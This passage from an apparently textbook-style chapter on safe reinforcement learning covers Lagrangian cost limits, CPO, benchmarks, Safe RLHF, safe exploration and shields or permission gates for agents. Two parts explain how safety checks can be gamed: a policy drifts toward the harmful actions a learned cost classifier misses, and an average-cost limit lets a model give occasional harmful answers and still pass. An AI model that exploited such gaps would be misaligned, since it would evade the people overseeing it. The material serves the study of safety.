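$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". Training alternates between two steps:

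1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on the reward $r-\lambda c$. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will do.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and update the price, with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\right)$$

The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

In the example, fast driving is worth $10-5\lambda$ and slow driving $6-\lambda$, so the two are equal at $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda$ starting at 0 and $\alpha=0.1$, the robot drives fast, its cost exceeds the limit by 2, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 per update. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, slow driving is better, so the robot slows down. Its cost is then 2 below the limit, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.2 per update until fast driving is better again. The robot keeps switching between breaking the limit and driving more cautiously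 than the limit requires. Over many updates this averages out to about the right mixture of fast and slow driving, but no individual policy produces that mixture.

A neural network also takes many updates to change its behaviour, and this delay makes the swings larger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the problem to the update rule, which makes $\lambda$ a running sum of how far the cost has been above or below the limit. While the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The penalty is then far too strong and pushes the cost well below the limit. Only then does $\lambda$ start to fall, and it is lowest when the cost rises back to the limit, so it oscillates a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. In one of the paper's simulated robot tasks, these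 oscillations continued throughout training.

The mathematics is that of a spring. If $x$ stands for the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ for the excess cost, and both steps run continuously, the parameters follow

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0$$

The last term pulls the policy towards the limit and the matrix $A$ acts as friction. With little friction, the policy overshoots.

Violations would occur during training even without the oscillations. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, the learner at first receives no penalty for harm, and only violations can raise $\lambda$. Stooke and colleagues also point out that the convergence proofs assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy, which implies many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Starting with a high $\lambda$ reduces early violations, but the robot then learns slowly.

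Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from industrial control, the PID controller, which many factories use to hold a temperature or pressure steady. With $e_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ for the excess after update $k$, the price is, in simplified form,

$$\lambda_k=\max\left(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\right)$$

The first term responds to the current excess and adds friction to the spring equation. The middle term is the old running sum. The last term responds to a rising cost, possibly before the cost reaches the limit. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Combining the three terms damped the waves and greatly reduced violations in the robot task. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes a remaining problem with the running sum, which grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy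 is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives old excesses gradually less weight.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method corrects the policy after it has broken the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep every update within the limit. To do this, CPO has to estimate whether a new policy would stay within the limit using only data from the current policy $\pi_k$.

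CPO makes this estimate with the *cost advantage* $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is how much more cost an action brings in a given state than the current policy's usual behaviour there. A matching advantage $A^{\pi_k}$ exists for reward. At each update, CPO looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

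The averages use actions from the new policy but states from the old one. This is inaccurate if the new policy leads the robot to different rooms, so the last condition limits how far the policy may move in one update. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the remaining error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

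This guarantee can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is about $1400\,\epsilon$. If the cost of each step is at most 1, even a policy that does harm at every step has a discounted cost of at most 100, so the bound rules out nothing once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that keeps to the limit exactly, but its steps become very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so they proposed CPO as a practical substitute.

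The bound also assumes that CPO solves each update problem exactly, using correct averages. In practice, CPO estimates the averages from samples and, as *TRC* (2023) explains, replaces the return and the cost with linear approximations and the KL term with a quadratic one. The update problem must also have a solution, which is certain only if the current policy is already within the limit, and an untrained network may not be. These gaps may be why *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists CPO without any safety guarantee during or after training. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a 2019 comparison.

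### Which cost to limit

Lagrangian methods and CPO usually limit the average cost, so a policy can stay within the limit and still cause rare disasters. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1. But most households would consider a robot that breaks someone's leg on one trip in a hundred less safe than one that brushes against someone's sleeve once per trip.

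The table shows five kinds of limit applied to the two policies. $C$ is the undiscounted total cost of an episode, and $c_t$ is the cost of a single step. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst cases, here the worst 1% of episodes.

| What the rule limits | Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 1$ | 1: passes | 1: passes |
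| Probability of a large cost | $\Pr(C>10)\le 0.005$ | 0: passes | 0.01: fails |
| Worst tail | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{1\%}(C)\le 10$ | 1: passes | 100: fails |
| Every episode | $\Pr(C\le 10)=1$ | Passes | Fails |
| Every step | $\Pr(c_t\le 1)=1$ for all $t$ | Passes | Depends |

B fails the every-step rule if its cost of 100 comes in a single step, but passes if the cost is spread over a hundred steps of 1 each. The rule suits sudden harms, such as a collision, better than harms that build up, such as a patient's total radiation dose.

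The rule on probability doesn't account for how bad the large costs are. A policy that costs 250 in 0.4% of episodes would pass both this rule and the expected-cost rule. It would fail the CVaR rule, because its worst 1% of episodes cost 100 on average. But CVaR is harder to work with. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits often don't fit the linear structure of a CMDP and need specialised algorithms, such as the trust-region method in *TRC*.

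Rare costs are also hard to learn from, whichever rule the designer chooses. About 60% of the time, running policy B for 50 episodes will produce no cost, and a Lagrangian method would then lower $\lambda$.

Wachi and colleagues compared seven common kinds of limit (CVaR is not among them) and proved how some convert into others. The most useful conversion is from a limit on the total to a limit on each step. The trick is to keep track of the remaining budget $\eta_t$:

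$$\eta_0=d,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, a robot with a budget of 10 that has used up 7 may incur at most 3 on its next step. Keeping every step within the remaining budget is the same as keeping the total within $d$. An algorithm called Sauté RL builds on this by including the remaining budget in the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out.

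The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is hard to limit directly, but it can't exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so limiting that number is enough. This limit can be much too strict. For example, a robot that gets stuck in an unsafe spot for 100 steps once in a thousand episodes has a 0.1% chance of entering one, but spends an average of 0.1 steps per episode there. A limit of 0.005 would reject it, although its probability of entering an unsafe state is only a fifth of that limit.

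The choice of limit also affects when a method can guarantee safety. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works that learn by interaction under an expected-cost limit. One has a guarantee that covers training, and five others have one that applies only after learning converges. Of the eight works on a fixed per-step limit, seven have a guarantee that covers training. These stronger guarantees generally require knowledge that many designers lack. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods for staying safe during learning typically assume that the transition probabilities are at least partly known.

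Learning from recorded data avoids violations during training because the policy does not act while it is learning. However, the resulting policies are often unsafe or too cautious when deployed. One such method lets the user request a return and a cost, but Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues found that the actual cost could be well above or below the request. They therefore adjust the requested values cautiously in the real environment, using a statistical model to predict which values are safe. They prove that this works with high probability if actions have nearly deterministic results. That assumption may be realistic for a robot arm in a factory cell, but it is less so for a robot in a home with young children.

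### What the benchmarks measure

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and its successor Safety-Gymnasium (2023) introduced a common set of tasks in which simulated robots earn reward for reaching goals or moving forward and incur costs for touching hazards or going too fast. They also established a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as the standard baseline.

These simulators were slow, so thorough comparisons took a long time. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this kind of benchmark to run on graphics processors in *CRAX*. They estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In Point Goal, for example, a small robot drives past hazards to a series of targets, and in Spider Lift a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some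 of its feet off the ground. They trained each method ten times from different random starts, for 500 million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

Across the 24 combinations of task and level, the table shows how often each method kept its average cost below 25 and how often it had the highest return among the methods that did. The last two columns give results for Point Goal at its hardest level.

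| Method | How it handles cost | Within limit (of 24) | Best safe return (of 24) | Return, Point Goal | Cost, Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 | 25.7 | 192.7 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 | 14.8 | 87.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned $\lambda$ | 23 | 2 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| PPO-PID | Learned $\lambda$ with PID control | 19 | 1 | 8.6 | 26.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 | 52.7 | 191.0 |
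| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 17 | 8 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | Limited policy updates, as in CPO | 20 | 6 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| CRPO | Alternates reward steps and cost steps | 14 | 3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |

The results for PPOCost, which used the same fixed penalty everywhere, are good evidence for learning the penalty instead. At the easiest level, the fixed penalty was far too weak for a block-pushing task, where the average cost was 150.8. It was stricter than necessary for a humanoid with a speed limit, where the cost was only 1.0 and PPO-Lagrangian earned about 10% more return while staying within the limit.

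PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit more often than the other methods, but it often sacrificed a lot of return to do so. On the hardest Spider Lift level, it and several other methods kept the cost near 1 but earned a return of zero, so a robot can count as safe without having learned anything useful.

Many of the failing policies, however, exceeded the limit only slightly. At the middle level, PPO-PID went over the limit of 25 on four of the eight tasks, but its average cost was never above 26.5. The count also uses each final policy's average over 128 test episodes, so it doesn't show how often individual episodes went over 25, and a policy like B could pass easily.

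On the hardest Point Goal level, P3O and FOCOPS got more than twice the return of PPO, which had no safety limit. PPO can't have been close to the best unconstrained policy there, so the comparison partly reflects how well each method learns. It also depends on settings unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting on the easiest block-pushing task, the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which was higher than FOCOPS's return.

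For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit during training, which final scores don't show. On the easiest level of the humanoid task with a speed limit, all four ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit. FOCOPS avoided violations mainly because it barely learned to walk, with a return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-PID had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either broke the limit, as Stooke and colleagues had intended.

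Earlier comparisons may be less reliable than they look. With three training runs per method, the 95% margin of error on CRAX averaged about 40% of the score, and with five runs it averaged about 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, but later runs gave different ones.

The tasks were harder to learn from camera images, which a household robot would largely have to rely on. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a safety limit. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than they did from direct sensor readings and didn't reliably keep to the limit.

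### Limits for language models

For a language model, the reward can be a score for helpfulness and the cost a score for harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge these two qualities separately. One network learns to predict the helpfulness judgements and another the harm judgements. Training then solves a constrained problem with the Lagrangian method:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(q,o)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[c_\psi(q,o)\right]\le d$$

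where $r_\phi$ and $c_\psi$ are the two networks' scores for answer $o$ to question $q$. Wachi and colleagues call this a representative way to balance helpfulness against harm.

When people judge helpfulness and harm separately, they don't have to decide whether a useful but risky answer is better than a safe refusal. They can mark the answer as both more helpful and more harmful, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. During training, $\lambda$ rises if the model's answers become too harmful on average, which favours refusals, and falls if the model refuses so much that its average harm is well below the limit.

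The limit here applies to the average over questions, so the problem with policy B returns. A model could answer 99 questions harmlessly, give detailed instructions for a poison in reply to the hundredth, and still meet its limit. If the cost network scores very safe answers below zero, those answers can cancel out harmful ones. A limit on each question would be closer to what people want, but it is stricter and relies on the cost network being right about every answer.

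### Who writes the cost function?

With a constrained method, the designer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty but still has to anticipate each harm, because the method does not limit harms that the cost function leaves out.

The cost function can be learned. People can train a classifier on examples they have labelled safe or unsafe, which Kushwaha and colleagues mention as an option for complex environments. Safe RLHF's cost network also learns from human judgements. Demonstrations can also suggest limits that nobody wrote down. If people carrying dishes always walk around the play mat, although the direct route crosses it, the mat may be off limits. But the detour could just be a habit, and it doesn't show how bad crossing the mat would be. Wachi and colleagues consider limits in plain language promising, given the progress of language models.

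Learning the costs makes it less likely that a harm will be left out, since people can often recognise harms they wouldn't have thought to list. But a learned cost function makes mistakes, and training tends to steer the policy towards them. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful action in twenty. During training, each harmful action it recognises has $\lambda c$ subtracted from its reward, while each one it misses keeps its full reward. The policy therefore shifts towards the harmful actions the classifier misses, much as it would exploit a badly specified reward. The measured cost would be well within the limit, and $\lambda$ would fall.

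## Safe exploration and automatic overrides

A constrained learner usually finds out how harmful an action is by taking it, so it has to try the dangerous actions that people want it to avoid. This is tolerable when the harm is a scuffed table leg, but a fall down the stairs could destroy a robot.

Avoiding this dilemma requires outside knowledge. As Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumptions about how the world responds to actions. Safe exploration methods differ mainly in their assumptions.

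### Exploring without a first accident

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel suggested that a learner should consider only policies that keep a high probability of returning to a known state, given what it has learned so far. A robot that falls down the stairs and breaks can't return to where it started, but much of the theory of exploration assumes that every state is reachable from every other. Enforcing their rule exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they used a faster method that also excludes some safe policies.

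The rule has the advantage of not requiring a list of dangers, but it doesn't prevent all harm. The robot can knock over a toddler and still drive back to its charger. The rule can also block irreversible actions that people may well want, such as pouring a cup of tea.

Another approach starts from a small region that the designers know to be safe and expands it as the learner gathers data. The learner fits a model of how the world moves. For each state and action, the model gives a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. If the uncertainty is honest, the true dynamics $f$ satisfy, with high probability,

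$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the confidence bounds. The learner takes only actions that are safe for every $f$ within the bounds. Suppose the model predicts that the robot stops 20 cm after braking on the hall carpet, give or take 15 cm. The robot then has to start braking at least 35 cm from the stairs. Some practice stops in the middle of the hall reduce the error to 5 cm, and the robot may now go 10 cm closer. It has learned about the edge without going near it, but only on the assumption that the carpet is much the same everywhere. If the carpet is worn smooth at the top of the stairs, the bounds are wrong where they matter most.

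A third approach relies on a trusted policy, perhaps one that engineers trained cautiously in a simulator. The learner experiments, and the trusted policy takes over when the situation becomes risky. The trusted policy can be slow and clumsy as long as it is safe. The difficulty is deciding when to hand over control, because even a safe policy can't prevent a crash if it takes over a car that is a metre from a wall at full speed.

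### SOOPER, step by step

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the second and third approaches in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a prior policy $\hat\pi$, a model of the dynamics with uncertainties, and a limit $d$ on the cost of an episode. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic forecast of what would happen if the robot took the action and the prior policy then drove for the rest of the episode:

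$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_p\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

The term with $\lambda_p$ adds a surcharge wherever the model is unsure. The learner's own action goes ahead only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d$$

that is, if the cost so far plus the forecast stays below the limit. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with a discounted forecast of 5 goes ahead. If the forecast is 7, the prior policy takes over.

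Between episodes, SOOPER refits the model to the new data and trains the learner's policy inside the model, where crashes are harmless. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 6 and the learner could safely earn 9, it does better by avoiding the handover. The learner also earns a bonus for visiting places where the model is unsure, which is how the safe region grows. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner still incurred high costs on two tasks, because its training included no signal that it was triggering the prior policy.

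The safety proof rests on four assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow the same bell curve at every step.
- Small changes in state or action cause only small changes in movement, reward and cost, and the designers know how small.
- The true dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, and the designers know a bound on their complexity.
- The prior policy keeps within the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that the designers consider possible at the start.

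If these hold and the model's confidence bounds contain the true dynamics, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected discounted cost of every episode, including the first, stays within $d$. Few methods that scale to neural networks have such a guarantee. But the guarantee only limits an average, so rare disasters remain possible. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work both limits on the probability of reaching particular states and learning in one continuous run, without resetting the robot to the start.

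The proof also requires a very large surcharge:

$$\lambda_p=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar C$ is at least the largest possible cost of one step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta_N=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the surcharge is about 3,000 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 30 to the forecast at each step, even though a step can cost at most 1. With that weight, the prior policy would choose nearly all the actions until the model was almost perfect. In the experiments the weight was an adjustable setting. On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, larger values still kept the cost within the limit, and smaller ones earned more reward.

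The working version also measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the program that Wendl and colleagues ran.

Their measurements are still encouraging. They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy had trained under. On all five, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and SOOPER earned at least about as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within it. They then trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real floor to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy at the time, so gentle touches added little. Over five training runs, the car came to earn roughly twice the reward of its prior policy, and the average measured cost never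 exceeded the limit, though the car may still have hit tyres.

A good prior policy also sped up learning. When the fallback was just to brake, the robot stayed safe but learned more slowly, and policies trained from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty differently. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete versions of the dynamics from the model and requires the policy to keep within a tightened limit in all of them. If at least one version is close to the truth, the real robot is safe too. They prove that with probability $1-\delta$ this is the case if

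$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\left(1-e^{-d_x\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds how far the truth may lie from the first guess, and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as the required closeness $\zeta$ gets tighter. With $B=2$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, four state variables require about 490,000 versions and eight require about 80 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice. As with SOOPER, the theorem explains why the method should work, but the evidence that the affordable version is safe comes from experiments.

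### How a shield decides

SOOPER's handover rule protects an average over the episode, whereas a *shield*, or safety filter, is usually meant to stop every action that could lead to harm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the core of a shield as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ has been verified as safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

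Checking only whether the next state breaks a rule isn't enough. A robot 10 cm from the stairs hasn't fallen yet, but at 0.8 metres per second it can no longer stop. The shield therefore needs the set of states from which the robot can stay out of trouble for good. In a small discrete task, engineers can compute this set backwards from a model:

1. Start with all states that break no rule.
2. Delete every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
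3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot in the set. The shield allows only such actions, so a robot that starts in the set stays there.

For machines that move continuously, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare three ways to do this. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability runs a similar backward calculation on a fine grid and finds nearly the largest possible safe set. A predictive safety filter computes no large set in advance. At each step it looks for a short plan that begins with the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe, and it adjusts the action if no such plan exists. A control barrier function sums up the safe set in a single number $b(x)$, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. In discrete time, an action $u$ has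 to satisfy

$$b\big(f(x,u)\big)-b(x)\ge-\alpha\big(b(x)\big)$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$ and $\alpha(r)\le r$. If $\alpha(r)=\kappa r$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the condition becomes $b(\text{next})\ge(1-\kappa)\,b(\text{now})$. The robot may use up a fraction $\kappa$ of its remaining safety margin per step, so the margin never falls below zero.

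Suppose the dish robot is 0.5 m from the stairs and rolls towards them at 0.8 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s per second, and the shield checks ten times a second. A natural barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$b=x-\frac{v^2}{2}=0.5-0.32=0.18\text{ m}$$

With $\kappa=0.2$, at least 0.144 m must remain after the next step. If the robot accelerates at $u$ during that step, negative values being braking, the leftover distance will be

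$$b(\text{next})=0.10-0.085\,u-0.005\,u^2$$

The policy outputs $u=0.5$, which would leave a margin of 0.056 m, so the shield rejects it. Coasting would leave only 0.10 m, which is still too little, so the robot has to brake at 0.53 or harder. Full braking leaves the margin at exactly 0.18 m, so a safe action always exists.

The choice of $\kappa$ matters. With $\kappa=1$, the shield would let the robot accelerate at the full 1 m/s per second, because this leaves a centimetre to spare. The robot would be safe in theory, but it would have to brake as hard as it can from then on.

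### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how the shield handles an unsafe action. The table shows what each of the three types does when the robot's proposed acceleration is 0.5 and $\kappa=0.2$.

| Type | What the shield does | Result | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Substitutes a known safe action, or a random one from the safe set | −1, if the substitute is full braking | A fixed substitute comes up far too often |
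| Projection | Picks the safe action closest to the proposed one | −0.53 | Actions on the border of the safe set come up too often |
| Masking | Offers the policy only safe actions | Something from −1 to −0.53 | The policy explores as usual within the safe set |

For a policy that chooses from a list, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}$$

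If the robot would go forward with probability 0.5, left with 0.3 and stop with 0.2, and going forward is unsafe, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

All three types interfere with learning in some way. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain the problem with replacement. If the policy proposes 0.5 or 1 and the shield brakes fully in both cases, the learner sees the same outcome and can't tell which proposal was worse. It may keep making unsafe proposals indefinitely, because they never have consequences.

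One remedy is to penalize the learner for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of shield on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms. Every shielded learner stayed safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest type, and penalizing learners for triggering the shield improved performance further.

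This is useful evidence for trying the simple method first, but it comes from two small tasks where the safe set could be computed in advance. The results may also understate how well masking can work. Nobody had published a way to mask continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues invented one, which shrinks the full range of actions around its midpoint. In the stairs example the midpoint is coasting, which is unsafe, so this form of masking wouldn't work there.

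Cao and colleagues prefer to intervene gradually. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the learner's action with that of a trusted policy:

$$\tilde a=(1-w)\,a+w\,a^{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. While $w$ is below 1, the learner's proposal still affects what happens, so the learner can improve it. The mixing also multiplies the variance of the learner's random experiments by $(1-w)^2$, so it experiments less near danger. But a mixture can still be unsafe. Near the stairs, an even mixture of accelerating at 0.5 and braking at 1 brakes at only 0.25, which the barrier condition forbids. Cao and colleagues use a simplified model of the safety margin to choose $w$ so that the estimated probability of an unsafe action stays below a set level. They allow an abrupt override as a last resort.

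An override can also speed up learning. Schoellig and colleagues added a barrier function to a standard learner that had to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within a stretch of track. With the barrier function, the learner kept the cart within bounds and reached high returns in fewer attempts than without it, presumably because it spent less time on attempts that were bound to fail.

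### Where the guarantees break

A shield is only as reliable as its model. Suppose someone has mopped the hall, and the robot's brakes now slow it by only 0.8 m/s per second. The robot could still stop in time, within 0.4 m. But the shield's model has $\kappa=1$, the value for dry tiles, so the shield lets the robot speed up. Its designers had proved this action safe under that model. A tenth of a second later the robot is 0.415 m from the edge and needs 0.506 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid an accident.

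The usual answer is to plan for the worst case. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that may be simple but must cover everything the real system could do that matters for safety. For example, a designer could calculate $b$ for the weakest brakes the robot might ever have, but would still need to know how weak those brakes could be. Krasowski and colleagues don't think safety can be proved without such a model.

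If engineers estimate the model from data, a single best estimate of each probability isn't enough to ensure safety. Suppose crossing a landing with a full tray sends the robot down the stairs 2% of the time. In 50 trial crossings there is a 36% chance of no fall, and a shield built on the observed frequency would then treat the landing as perfectly safe. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. After 50 crossings without a fall, the range would extend up to about 6%, and the shield would plan for that 6% risk.

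Their shield keeps a budget $y$, the probability of disaster that is still allowed. A random choice $\rho$ among actions is acceptable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\left[\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[v(s')\big]\right]\le y$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of plausible transition probabilities and $v(s')$ is the budget that the next state $s'$ will receive. A disaster uses up a budget of 1. Other states must receive at least as much as the risk that even the most careful behaviour can't rule out from there. If the household accepts a 3% chance of a fall, the robot can't simply cross the landing at a possible 6%. It may toss a coin and cross on heads, but then it has no budget left for later risks.

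Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that meet the safety limit under the worst plausible probabilities. In their experiments, the shield always met the limit, while a leading shield built on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated it. The learner's return grew as their shield had more data.

Collecting this data through 50 trial crossings of the landing would be risky, though. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the data comes from records of earlier use or from a simulator. The house may have changed since the records were made, and a simulator has its own errors.

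Objects the robot can't see are a separate problem. Krasowski and colleagues assume that sensors report the full state with a limited error, which a shield can easily allow for. If the distance sensor may be off by 10 cm, the shield treats a reading of 50 cm as 40 cm, and the margin shrinks from 18 cm to 8 cm. But no error limit covers a child behind a closed door, because the sensors don't report the child at all. Shields exist for tasks where the robot can observe only part of the state, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the guarantees of these shields also require known dynamics.

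The most thorough methods become impractical in large state spaces. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 cells for distance and speed, but a trillion for six variables, and a robot arm on wheels has more than six. Schoellig and colleagues report that a barrier function takes less computation to obtain, but it usually covers only part of the true safe set, and finding one for a complicated machine is generally difficult. Once the grid or barrier function is ready, checking an action takes little computation. Predictive filters avoid the large calculation in advance but require more computation at every step. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make both barrier functions and predictive filters harder to set up.

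A shield can also be too cautious. If it allows for every possible movement of every person in the room, it may rule out every action, including standing still, because a child could run into a parked robot. Krasowski and colleagues observe that engineers therefore often settle for a weaker standard, under which a collision doesn't count if the other party made it unavoidable. This may be the only workable choice for cars and robots, but "provably safe" then means that the machine won't be at fault, though a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody will get hurt.

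Finally, a shield needs a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can evaluate. Distance to the stairs is easy to define, but carrying a knife carelessly past a toddler is not. Schoellig and colleagues describe early work on common-sense requirements like this. A learned model could judge what counts as careless, but, as with a learned cost function, the shield would protect only against the dangers the model recognises.

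### What has reached real machines

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning among 620 search results. Most of the 47 used simulators, and only a few reported experiments with physical machines.

The newer review by Schoellig and colleagues covers ten years of conference sessions on combining learning with control, with 182 papers in total. The applications include racing cars, drones, power electronics, industrial processes and the gradual reduction of medication. It doesn't count how many are in everyday use. It reports "only a few applications in hardware" for one technique, training a fast neural network to imitate a slower planner that respects safety limits, although these include production-grade control units for cars.

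Some of the most impressive machines make little use of shields. The review cites drones that race at champion level and four-legged robots that learned to walk in simulation, and it lists no built-in safety guarantee for the general kind of reinforcement learning behind them. Engineers often prepare these policies for the real world by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training. This helps, but according to the review it is hard to predict how much the extra robustness will reduce performance. Researchers are extending control theory to larger machines, partly by giving up some of its guarantees. For drones, they have built safety filters into the training, while the review's example for humanoid robots uses control theory to shape the reward.

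The physical tests of safe exploration are even smaller. Wendl and colleagues used a model car in a fenced-off area, and Cao and colleagues used a pole on a cart. These are sensible places to begin because engineers can write down the dynamics and a failure does little damage, but neither is true in a family kitchen.

### A shield for an agent on a computer

The same scheme also applies to a language-model agent that works on a computer. The agent proposes a command, and a separate program checks it before it runs. Permission gates on tools are simple shields of this kind.

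Such a shield can check anything that has an exact definition and is visible in the command or the computer's records. It can block writes outside one folder, contact with an address that isn't on a list, or payments above a limit. It can also keep a running total, much as SOOPER does, and block a purchase that would take the day's spending over budget.

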